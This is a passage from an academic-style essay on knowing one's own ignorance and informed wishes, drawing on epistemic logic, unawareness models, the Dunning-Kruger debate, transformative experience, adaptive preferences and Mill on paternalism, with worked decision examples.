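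Fine accepts that his result about IIp fails in T, a weaker logic without positive introspection, where a person can consistently know about their ignorance at any order. But the proof about Rumsfeld ignorance doesn't use positive introspection, so it still works in T. Rumsfeld ignorance is the kind that matters for the awareness requirement, so the requirement's defenders cannot avoid the problem by rejecting S4.

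One might ask only that people believe they are second-order ignorant, rather than know it. Fine observes that a version of his result about second-order ignorance (IIp) also holds for belief, given similar principles. Mixing the two standards makes a difference, though. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan 2025) shows that Rumsfeld ignorance can be defined using only ignorance *whether*, as long as "know" means the same thing throughout, and that this makes some of Fine's results trivial. Fan therefore lets the two layers differ, so that one might concern knowledge and the other belief. Similarly, a patient could believe, without contradiction, that she does not know whether the drug is safe and also that she does not *know* that she doesn't know. For most practical purposes, though, she has already noticed the gap in her knowledge and can ask about it.

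A much stronger assumption, negative introspection, would remove the problem. Under this assumption, which is part of the logic S5, anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. If the patient is ignorant whether p, she does not know p and does not know its opposite. By negative introspection, she knows both of these facts about herself, so she knows that she is ignorant. Rumsfeld ignorance could then never occur, and everyone would automatically meet the awareness requirement.

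Fine considers whether people could, in principle, detect their own second-order ignorance by listing everything they know and seeing that the answer to a question is missing. His theorem shows that this method cannot always work, since it would sometimes give people knowledge that they cannot have. It can fail for the mistaken patient, for example, because she would write "trials found no long-term harm" on her list and see nothing wrong with the entry.

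### A gap without a name

The patient may still be able to know that she has missed *something*. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* presents a logic in which someone can know that there is a fact they are unaware of without knowing which fact it is. It does this by adding the phrase "there is some statement such that". The logic could not represent people who are *unsure* whether they have thought of everything, so Halpern's (2009) *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* revises it. Being unsure is probably more common. A patient leaving a clinic often wonders if she has forgotten to ask something, and sometimes she has forgotten nothing.

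Fine shows that this kind of knowledge has a limit. In S4, nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one question on a finite list. Suppose the patient knows that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of two things, the drug's effect on her liver and its effect on her kidneys. Say it is the liver. Then for all she knows, she does know the drug's effect on her liver. If she did, she would know that she was not second-order ignorant about it. She would still know that she was second-order ignorant about at least one of the two, so she would know that it was the kidneys. But nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about a particular question. The same reasoning shortens any longer finite list by one question at a time until only one is left.

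The argument works only if the list comes to an end. It doesn't rule out a person knowing that there is some question they have never listed, which is the kind of knowledge Halpern and Rêgo describe.

Even with a finite list, people can have good evidence that some of what they feel sure of is false. If a patient finds out that 3 of the 20 things she felt sure of about her last medicine were false, she has good reason to expect mistakes among the 20 things she feels sure of about this one. She may not know that there are any, but she can still decide to check. *We Don't Know We Don't Know* defends the bolder claim that people can justifiably assert their own second-order ignorance even though they cannot know it. The paper treats an assertion as justified when there is a proof of it, and links proof to knowledge only by the condition that if a claim has a proof, nobody knows it to be false.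 This makes the paper's position consistent, but someone who had such a proof would normally know its conclusion. The patient's past mistakes are a more ordinary reason for doubt, and they do not have to amount to a proof.

These results affect the three versions of the awareness requirement differently. Under the most demanding version, a patient must be aware of every relevant gap in her knowledge that she could reasonably discover. A patient who fails to meet it cannot know which gap she has missed, and even one who meets it may find it hard to confirm that she has, because she would have to know that there were no more gaps to find.

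A patient can more easily meet the version that requires her to know only that there is some relevant gap in her knowledge, and if she knows this, she can usually tell that she does. The weakest version requires only that she would admit a gap if someone pointed it out. Fine's proof does not rule this out, because she does not have to find the gap herself. How readily people admit such gaps is a question for psychology.

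### Questions outside a person's grasp

The logics that Fine uses represent ignorance by the possibilities a person has not ruled out. This works well for error, as with the mistaken patient, who has wrongly ruled out the possibility that there were no trials. The approach works less well for unawareness, because a person who has never thought of a question has not sorted the possibilities at all. These logics also imply that everyone knows every logical truth, including truths about things they have never heard of.

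*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that his country could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France". A logic based only on possibilities cannot distinguish the two statements, so it implies that William was ignorant of both or of neither.

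Their solution is to give each statement a topic and to add a condition about which topics a person grasps:

- A person is ignorant whether p if and only if they do not grasp the topic of p, or they have ruled out neither p nor its opposite.
- A person is in error about p if and only if they grasp the topic, p is true, and p is false in every other situation they regard as possible.

Someone who fails to grasp a topic is therefore ignorant of it but cannot be in error about it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo call this complete ignorance, a term they take from Rik Peels.

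On their definitions, "she is ignorant whether p" has the same topic as p. So someone who does not grasp the topic of p is also ignorant whether they are ignorant, and so on at every order. Fine reached a similar conclusion about second-order ignorance by assuming positive introspection, but here the conclusion follows from the lack of a concept.

This describes Fred well, but not the unaware patient, who already has the concepts she needs. Kubyshkina and Petrolo mention that ignorance of questions a person has not considered would also serve their purpose. But to cover the patient, the condition would have to concern what she has thought about, not what she can grasp.

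Economists have had trouble with unawareness too. They usually model knowledge with a state space, a set of possible states of the world, and specify which states a person cannot rule out. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) names three standard properties that unawareness is supposed to have:

- *Plausibility*: someone who is unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
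- *KU introspection*: nobody knows, of a particular thing, that they are unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each sounds reasonable, but in 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that a standard model cannot have all of them if anyone is ever unaware of anything. Let U be the statement that the patient is unaware of the drug's possible effect on her grandchildren, and suppose U is true.

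1. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that U.
2. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that U.
3. By KU introspection, she never knows that U, so "she does not know that U" is true in every state.
4. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. So she *does* know that she does not know that U, which contradicts step 2.

Researchers disagree about what to give up. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening one axiom and allowing states to be partial. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) deny that the theorem rules out standard models. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them. For the patient, the important property is KU introspection, which seems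 hard to give up, because if she knew that she had never thought of the effect on her grandchildren, she would be thinking of it.

### Planning for the unforeseen

Someone who knows they have probably missed something still has to decide what to do. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who learns what causes what by trying things out. In the basic model, she is certain that the truth is among the causal theories she is considering, even after surprises have repeatedly forced her to abandon earlier ones. The paper then describes an "introspectively unaware" agent, who realises that she may have left out some theories but does not know which ones. If she did, she could give each a small probability.

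The paper compares this with a 2017 theory by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø of how people choose when they are aware of their unawareness. In this theory, a person can treat "something I have not thought of" as one more possible outcome and give it a probability and a value.

It is hard to say what probability and value the patient should give to an unforeseen result. Suppose, as before, that the drug's relief is worth 10 to her, and that she gives a probability of 0.05 to some unforeseen result. If she values that result at −40, taking the drug is worth 10 − (0.05 × 40) = 8. If she values it at −400, taking the drug is worth 10 − (0.05 × 400) = −10. Her choice depends on which value she picks, but she cannot examine a result she has not foreseen to see how bad it would be, and it might even be good. Going without the drug could also have unforeseen results. If she gives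 these the same probability and value, they cancel out, and she should choose as if she had considered neither.

If 4 out of 80 similar drugs had turned out to do serious harm that nobody expected, 0.05 would be a reasonable first estimate of the chance that this one will too. But somebody has to decide which drugs are similar, and the record includes only the harms that someone has discovered. The patient may do better to give up on an exact number and choose a treatment she can stop if something goes wrong.

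### Asking people to explain

Asking people to explain how something works can make them notice some of the gaps in their understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood various devices, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked, including a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called people's initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

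In later experiments they found a similar drop for natural phenomena such as tides. The drop was smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and they found no comparable drop for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. One likely reason is that people can easily test whether they know a capital, because a name either comes to mind or doesn't. People seldom test their understanding of a zip, because they have no reason to while it works.

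The students lowered their ratings without learning anything new about zips, just by trying to explain how one works. This is consistent with Fine's proof, because once they noticed that they could not explain a zip, their ignorance was no longer second-order. But someone else had asked them the question. A doctor could use the same method by asking the unaware patient what she thinks the drug will do to her over twenty years. The patient would probably find that she had nothing to say. The mistaken patient would say "nothing bad", so the doctor would also have to ask how she knows.

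People may discover that they understand a policy much less well than they thought and still want it just as much. Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), asked Americans to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, the participants rated their understanding lower, and their opinions of the policies became more moderate. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three replications with a total of about a thousand participants. Explaining a policy still lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it did not make their opinions more moderate.

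### Whether the least skilled are the least aware

The best-known research suggests that people are worst at noticing their ignorance when they know the least. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, better than only about 12 per cent of the group, but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

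Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people often need the same skill to judge an answer as to produce it. A student who doesn't know a rule of grammar will not see that a sentence breaks it. In their last experiment, 140 students took a logic test, and half then received a short lesson in solving that type of problem. After the lesson, the weakest students judged their earlier performance more accurately.

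Critics reply that much of the pattern could come from the statistics. If researchers sort people into quarters by their scores, those in the bottom quarter will average about the 12th percentile whatever the test is. Suppose that everyone, good or bad, puts themselves at the 62nd percentile:

| Quarter of the group | Average actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
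| Bottom | 12.5 | 62 | +49.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62 | +24.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 62 | −0.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 62 | −25.5 |

In this example everyone makes the same guess, yet the weakest students seem to overestimate themselves enormously and the strongest seem modest. Luck adds to the effect. Some people are in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their higher estimate may fairly describe how they usually do.

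Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to avoid these problems in a 2020 study of 929 people, who estimated their own intelligence and took an intelligence test. They checked whether estimates became less accurate as scores fell, instead of dividing people into quarters. They found no significant sign of this and concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths reached a different conclusion in 2021 after repeating two of the original experiments with several thousand people online. They compared mathematical models of how people might arrive at their estimates. In the best-fitting model, low scorers were worse at telling whether their individual answers were right.

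Even if the critics are correct, their explanation gives little reason to think that people can detect their own ignorance. In the table, the weakest students have no less insight into their performance than the others, but only because *nobody's* estimate depends on how well they did.

Percentiles also measure only indirectly whether someone meets the awareness requirement. A student may know exactly which five of her twenty answers were guesses and still misjudge her rank, because she does not know how the others did. A patient deciding about a drug needs to know which questions about it she cannot answer, not whether she understands it better than other patients. Asking her to explain the drug's effects tests this much more directly.

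## Whether facts can replace experience and correct a person's values

Once a doctor's questions have shown a patient which facts about her drug she lacks, someone can tell her those facts, or tell her that nobody knows them. This works only for things one person can tell another, and she may instead lack an experience. She may also know the facts and still misjudge her life because of what she values, or because she thinks so little of herself.

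### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposes that people who know both options should judge between them, and he applies this idea to pleasures that he thinks differ in kind. He holds that if nearly all people who have experienced two pleasures firmly prefer one, it is the better one, and that if they disagree, the majority decides. A contented fool may prefer his own life to that of a discontented Socrates, but Mill gives the fool's opinion no weight because the fool knows only his own kind of life.

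The fool cannot become a competent judge by reading about philosophy or by admitting that he has never felt what Socrates feels. The admission gives him a reason to trust people who have known both kinds of pleasure, but he still cannot compare the two himself.

One objection is that people who have experienced both what Mill calls higher and lower pleasures sometimes settle for the lower. Mill replies that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher. He compares this capacity to a tender plant, which dies if a person's work and company do not sustain it. People then turn to lower pleasures because those are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

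A judge of two pleasures must still be able to enjoy both, and experience can destroy the ability to enjoy either one. A critic who has spent thirty years on difficult novels, for example, may be a poor judge of thrillers. Mill also needs a way to tell a lost capacity from a change of mind without assuming that poetry is better than darts. He could check whether a former poetry reader still enjoys a poem when she hears one. If she does but still prefers to play darts, her preference should count as evidence that darts is the better pleasure.

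Sometimes the experience that informs a judge also changes the standard she applies. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and regret not writing it. She can learn what writing the novel is like only by writing it, but her regret would then come from her new standards, and it is unclear why those should determine whether she writes it.

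### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul brought such choices to wide attention in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her two main definitions. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences or to revise how she experiences being herself.

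Pettigrew illustrates epistemic transformation with Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has always lived in a black-and-white room. No matter how much she has read about red objects, she learns what it is like to see red only when she steps outside. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives parenthood as the standard example of personal transformation. Other parents cannot tell you what it will be like to be you once you have a child.

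Friedman sets out Paul's argument in detail. Its core is as follows:

1. A person chooses rationally only if her preferences between the outcomes rest on information about them.
2. The usual way to get this information is to imagine each outcome and what it would be like.
3. Nobody can do this properly for an epistemically transformative experience.
4. A person can use other information, such as statistics, but a choice based on it is not authentically her own.
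5. So she cannot make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

Choices about experiences a person has never had are a problem for the idea that people's wishes are informed once they know what they do not know. A woman deciding whether to adopt a child may know exactly which question she cannot answer, namely what being a parent would be like for her. Because she recognises her ignorance, she may meet even the strictest version of the awareness requirement. But she cannot inform her wish as she would when choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, by remembering both and imagining eating each. She also cannot wait for the answer before deciding, because she will learn it only after she adopts, and she cannot try being a parent for a month first.

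She also may not be able to describe all the gaps in her knowledge, even though she knows they exist. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, argue that such choices are best seen as cases where a person anticipates "awareness growth". The woman expects parenthood to make her aware of possibilities she has not yet thought of.

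Friedman doubts that any of this prevents the woman from having an informed preference. The woman lacks "exact phenomenal information", the part of knowing what something is like that comes only from experiencing it, but she can still know a great deal about the costs, the moral questions and what it is like to spend time with children. Similarly, people who have never been mauled by a shark can rationally prefer not to be. Someone might find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously.

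The shark example shows that people don't always need to know exactly how something feels. But the example works because every plausible account of a mauling gives a reason to avoid it. Parents' accounts of parenthood differ, and some would encourage the woman to adopt while others would put her off, so the information she lacks is relevant to her decision.

Friedman also points out that ordinary decision theory does not make such choices irrational. Under that theory, whether a choice is rational depends on the preferences and beliefs a person has, and mostly not on where the preferences came from. A woman who strongly wants a child can therefore act rationally, by that standard, in trying to have one. The conflict arises only when Paul adds that her preference must be informed and that she must inform it by imagining the outcome.

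### Using other people's experience

Even if the woman cannot imagine being a parent, she can estimate how much she would value it. In an example from Pettigrew, 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, and is sure that her application to adopt will succeed, adopting has an expected value of

(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

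If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should not adopt. Seven in ten parents value being a parent positively, but the other three value it so negatively that the average is below 0. The calculation uses only how much people value parenthood and does not tell her what it is like.

Paul accepts that people can make such estimates, but thinks that relying on them alienates people from their own decisions, because they would let "Big Data" settle their future instead of their own reasons and values. Pettigrew replies that using other people's values as evidence of one's own is different from adopting them. Someone who copies the majority's moral views need not think that those views reveal what she herself believes is right. The woman consults the figures because they are evidence of how *she* is likely to value being a parent.

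This seems right. A patient who asks how many people a drug makes sick is still making her own decision. Friedman finds it hard to see how acting on a deeply held wish for a child could be alienating, wherever the wish came from.

The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different objection, which Pettigrew discusses. She holds that a person's degree of confidence gives her a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. Figures for parents in general may not give the woman such knowledge, because she also belongs to narrower groups, such as adoptive parents or parents with a lot of help from relatives. In the second row below, the figures are invented:

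| Group | Value it at −12 | Value it at 3 | Value it at 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parents | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.8 |
| Adoptive parents with similar family help | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.6 |

If the woman cannot rule out either set of figures, what she should do depends on the rule for choosing when probabilities are uncertain. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one set, so she may either adopt or remain childless. A strict rule allows only an option that is best on both sets. Neither option is, so the strict rule forbids both and is no use to her, since she has to do one or the other.

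She can become better informed by looking for figures about parents like herself, but only if it occurs to her that such parents might differ from the average. If it doesn't, she will take −0.8 as the answer. Testimony and statistics can partly replace the experience she lacks, but they raise further questions that she may not notice.

### Values that change

A woman deciding whether to have a child might learn from good statistics how much she would value parenthood once she became a parent. But parenthood might change her values, and she would still have to decide whether her later values should count now.

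Pettigrew contrasts this with changes in belief. Suppose you think that tomorrow you will put the probability of rain at either 0.9 or 0.3, and that the two are equally likely. If you expect to respond rationally to new evidence, you should put it at 0.6 today, because your later self will know more than you do. But rationality does not require you to defer to your later values in this way. Erik would love a trip to a white-knuckle theme park now, but probably won't enjoy one when he is ninety. He need not have learned anything in the meantime that shows he was wrong to like such trips.

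Erik still has a good reason not to pay for a trip that he can take only at ninety. The answer is less obvious for Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but expects to prefer giving the money to his children once he retires. If his later values always took priority, he could never bind himself to a cause he expected to stop caring about.

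Pettigrew proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of their past, present and future values. His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction, and conservation work would suit her. Police work would frustrate her as she is, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she would probably come to value conformity more. He gives her these values:

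| When Aneri judges | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 5 |
| Later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

Each job gets its value from the selves who exist if she chooses it. If we ignore her past values and give her present self the weight *w*, the totals are:

- police work: 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*)
- conservation work: 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

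Police work scores higher than conservation if *w* is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. If her present and future selves count equally, police work scores 6.5 and she should join the police. If her present self has a weight of 0.8, police work scores 4.4 and she should choose conservation.

The result depends heavily on the figures. Pettigrew first says that police work would suit Aneri's later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If we replace the 10 with 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below 0.2.

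Aneri's present and future values also have to be on a common scale before they can be averaged, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have to be converted first. Giving everybody's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1 would let a man make a lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse tortures. Pettigrew suggests that people can instead judge how much their values have changed by comparing differences between outcomes. However, Aneri has to choose before she is in the best position to make that comparison.

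The answer can even change with the level of detail in which the outcomes are described. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When the description distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted Sophie, and the parent's values shift with the evidence about which she is, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. That is difficult for someone who expects parenthood to change what she cares about in ways she cannot foresee.

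We also need not treat a person's later approval as proof that she chose well. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants a baby but has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in two weeks. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she values having it more than having any other. Most people would still think she should wait.

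### Celie and Quoyle

A person's present acceptance of her life can also be misleading. Hawkins calls this the horizon problem. Barriers around people or within them can limit their horizons, so that they don't see their circumstances as they are.

One of her examples is Celie, from Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*. Her stepfather abuses her and then forces her to marry a man who beats her, treats her like a slave and constantly tells her she is stupid and ugly. Celie wants the beatings to stop, but she accepts this life for years. She leaves only after getting to know two women, Sofia and Shug Avery, who refuse to put up with such treatment.

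Another is Quoyle, from Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*. He grows up unloved and full of self-loathing, then marries Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with other men. Quoyle adores her, and when she dies in a car crash while leaving him for someone else, he cannot stop mourning her.

Celie and Quoyle already know the most obvious facts. She knows that some women leave violent husbands, and he knows that he could get a divorce and change the locks. With full information, Celie would also know how women live on their own, that she is talented at sewing, and that other people could love her. Hawkins agrees that such facts might help, but denies that they are sure to. A sense of one's own worth is partly a feeling, and feelings do not always follow beliefs. Talented people with low self-esteem, for example, can spend years in therapy despite obvious successes.

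Full-information accounts face a serious problem here, because Celie's informed counterpart might know that other lives are happier and still think that Celie does not deserve them. These accounts cannot simply count "Celie matters as much as anyone else" as a fact the counterpart is missing, because it is a value judgement.

### Whether the values are her own

Sumner added an autonomy requirement to his information test because he recognised that facts alone might not be enough. Under this requirement, a person's values must really be her own.

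He was responding to the economist Amartya Sen, who warned that people with very little hope learn to take pleasure in small mercies. One of Sen's examples is a dominated housewife. Hawkins imagines her as exhausted, lonely and malnourished, because in her community men and boys eat first. She believes that wives should obey their husbands. If she believed this only because she thought women were less intelligent, the facts could undermine her belief. But she may simply value obedience, and then learning about happier women elsewhere might lead her to disapprove of them.

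Sumner favours an approach like the philosopher John Christman's for deciding which values are a person's own. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if she would have resisted acquiring it had she been able to reflect and paid attention to the process. Hawkins accepts that this approach can work. In the film *Water* (2005), set in 1930s India, an older widow named Shakuntala hears that families invented the harsh rules for widows to save the cost of supporting them. The idea shocks her, but by the end she asks for help getting a seven-year-old widow away to a better life.

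The approach fails if the person had no reason to resist. Suppose the dominated wife's loving parents sent her to a school that taught obedience every day, and forbade her to speak to neighbours who thought differently. People who value open inquiry would object to such an education, but as a child she had not yet learned to value it. She trusted her parents, so she might have accepted what they were doing even if she had watched it closely, and under this approach her values would then count as her own.

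Hawkins also argues that a better test of whether a person's values are their own would not solve the problem. She retells Quoyle's story without the abuse. He is born unusually sensitive to rejection, to parents who admire good-looking, assertive people, and he adopts their standards to win their approval. But he is shy and awkward, so he keeps failing to meet those standards and comes to despise himself. Nobody has manipulated him, and his own nature partly explains the result. His low opinion of himself may be authentic in every sense that matters to Sumner, but it still leaves him vulnerable to Petal Bear.

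A theory could require a reasonable level of self-esteem. But people judge what level is reasonable largely by the choices it leads to, and they cannot call those choices bad without a prior view of what is good for a person. This is awkward for theories that let each person's own outlook settle what is good for them. Such theories can require information because almost everyone agrees that it improves judgement, but far fewer people would agree that a particular level of self-esteem does.

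Hawkins would give up part of this deference. She still holds that a life is good for someone only if it is good from the inside, but people living a bad life may be unable to see that it is bad. The dominated wife might therefore be better off in a life that she cannot now see the point of, provided she would appreciate it if she lived it and held the values that go with it.

This fits Celie's story well, but it needs a limit, because with enough training people might come to appreciate almost any life, including one of obedience. Hawkins suggests a possible limit when she says that the wife's values are not just unusual but also prevent her from appreciating how bad acute suffering is. An outsider can point to her hunger and loneliness without first deciding that obedience is bad in itself.

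### Sour grapes

Adaptive preferences are those people form by adjusting to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes a type the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. In Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The fox's false belief results from his adaptation and is not its original cause. Tasting the grapes might still correct that belief, but the dominated wife may have no such belief to correct.

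Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are a reason not to idealise, whereas many subjectivists think they show why we must. He thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace adapted attitudes by appealing to autonomy or any other ideal condition. In his view, a theory that counts actual attitudes can still explain why the well-being of people who have adapted to oppression includes more than getting what they have learned to want.

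Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, explains how a theory that bases a person's good on their actual wishes can still criticise those wishes. In one example, a young man longs to be a philosopher, but has a false idea of the job and gets upset when anyone tries to correct it. Lemaire holds that the career is still good for the young man now, because otherwise other people could treat what matters to him as if it were nothing. But his wish is open to criticism, since it is likely to end in disappointment, and what is good for him will change when his attitudes do. A friend might therefore help him discover what the job is like, or interest him in something he would enjoy for longer.

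Such a theory can treat Celie much as it treats the sheltered monk. Her acceptance of her marriage may count for something, but her wish not to be beaten also counts, as does everything she would come to want and get after leaving. The theory does not rely on an informed counterpart, so it does not matter that one might despise her too.

The theory is less convincing when people adapt completely. Lemaire grants that one set of desires can be better for a person than another because it is easier to fulfil. That makes sense for a climber who loses a leg and takes up chess. But if a community trained a woman to want only to serve, and she got what she wanted, the theory would imply that she was doing well. The wife in Hawkins's example has not adapted that far, because she is still hungry, lonely and sad.

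### When knowing about the gap helps

If the woman who is considering adoption did not realise that she cannot imagine parenthood, she might trust a rosy picture of it, value it at 10 and apply at once. Like the patients, she needs to know about the gap before she can ask others about it or accept the risk. But knowing about it does not give her the experience she would need to be a competent judge in Mill's sense.

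Aneri needs to know that police work would probably change her values. Otherwise she will compare a score of 3 for police work with 5 for conservation and choose conservation, even if her later self should count equally, which would raise the score for police work to 6.5. Once she knows this, she still has to decide how much her later self should count, and learning more facts about the two jobs will not settle that.

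Being aware of what she does not know would probably do little for Celie. She may know that she has no idea how she would manage alone, yet see no reason to find out because she thinks she deserves nothing better. It might help her more to realise that her low opinion of herself came from years of her husband's insults, though Hawkins doubts that even this would be sure to change it. In the novel, Celie changes slowly through her friendships with Sophia and Shug. Quoyle changes after a kind aunt persuades him to move to Newfoundland, where he makes friends and finds work he is good at.

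## When someone else may act on a person's presumed wishes

Quoyle's aunt persuades him to go to Newfoundland. If he had refused, she might still have been right that he would be happier there, but that would not obviously have entitled her to force him onto the ferry. Even someone who knows that a person's wish is uninformed, and can work out what the person would want with better information, needs a reason to act on that informed wish instead of the actual one.

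### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man who starts to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that an official, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill treats the case differently if harm is possible but not certain. Only the man can then judge whether his reasons for crossing are worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

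Before the warning, the man is in second-order ignorance, because he either assumes the bridge is sound or has never thought about it. After it, he still does not know whether the bridge will hold, but he knows that he does not know. He can therefore test the planks, go round by the road, or decide that catching his train is worth the danger. If he walks on, he accepts the risk, as the aware patient does when she takes her drug. Anyone who then drags him back overrules his judgement about the risk, whereas before the warning he had made no such judgement.

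This also limits how long anyone may hold him. An official may have no time to warn a man who is two steps from a rotten plank, but can explain the danger once the man is back on the bank. Mill's argument therefore allows the official to hold him only long enough to explain. If the man dismisses the warning, the official should ask why, since the man may have repaired the bridge that morning.

A hospital patient who refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding, when there is no time to correct him, is in much the same position as Mill's walker, yet current practice forbids operating on him by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes several reactions. Julian Savulescu has defended forced care in somewhat similar cases, arguing that it goes against only a "mere desire", not a rational one. Others hold that a patient's "no" to an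 intervention in his body can be binding even when he lacks the information for a valid "yes". David Enoch suggests that autonomy here simply means having the final say over certain matters, however uninformed one is. The entry objects that autonomy then could not explain why one's body is among those matters.

The second reaction best fits the differences between the cases. The walker and the patient are similarly ignorant, but the patient has refused an operation that would cut him open, while the walker has refused nothing and would lose a few minutes by turning back.

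### How people use the power to intervene

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested how far people follow Mill when they can overrule somebody else. In two experiments, one participant, the Chooser, faced a choice between a safe sum and a lottery. The lottery had a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing, and on average it paid only €1 more than the safe sum. Another participant, the Choice Architect, knew the odds and could either let the Chooser decide or impose an option. Choice Architects earned nothing extra either way.

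In the first experiment, 300 students in Cologne each decided whether to intervene for Choosers who would see between zero and a thousand sample draws of the lottery, or learn its exact odds. The students intervened less often when the Choosers would know more.

In the second experiment, 600 students from Cologne and Maastricht made decisions for five Choosers:

| What the Chooser knew about the odds | What the Choice Architects did |
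|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% intervened |
| The exact odds | About 8% intervened |
| Everything or nothing, with equal probability | 31% intervened |
| Whatever the Choice Architect decided to reveal | About 80% revealed the odds |
| Nothing, but the Choice Architect knew what he would choose with full information | Those who intervened gave weight to his preference and to their own |

The third result is odd, since one would expect a rate between 8 and 22 per cent. Grossmann can only speculate about the reason.

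The fifth Chooser matters most for informed wishes, because the Choice Architects did not have to guess what he would want. Among those who intervened and shared his preference for the safe sum, 43 of 54 imposed it. Among those who shared his preference for the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed the lottery. So nearly half of this second group imposed an option that neither they nor the informed Chooser preferred. They may have thought the safe option more respectable, or feared feeling guilty if they lost someone else's money.

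Grossmann's model measures how much weight interveners give to their own preferences. If φ is that weight, then:

value of imposing an option = φ × (own preference) + (1 − φ) × (Chooser's preference)

The Choice Architect's own preference has weight φ, and the Chooser's informed wish has the remaining weight. Mill's view requires φ to be 0. For the fifth Chooser, φ was estimated at 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Each preference counts as 1 for the favoured option and 0 for the other, so if the Choice Architect likes the safe sum and the Chooser would want the lottery, the safe sum scores 0.43 and the lottery 0.57. The Chooser's informed wish prevails, but so narrowly that small influences could reverse the decision.

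Most people revealed the odds, but those who did not were more likely to intervene. Among the 290 who could both inform the fourth Chooser and intervene, 15 of the 236 who revealed the odds intervened, compared with 13 of the 54 who did not. People were also about 13 percentage points less likely to reveal the odds when they seemed to expect uninformed Choosers to lean towards the option they themselves favoured. Grossmann suggests that health officials do something similar when they do not correct the public's exaggerated beliefs about the dangers of smoking.

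The participants were students making decisions about small sums. The experiments also leave out second-order ignorance, because an uninformed Chooser, like the walker after the warning, could see that the odds were missing. People still intervened more often for him than for the informed Chooser. Whether they would intervene even more often for someone who did not know that anything was missing is unknown.

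### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

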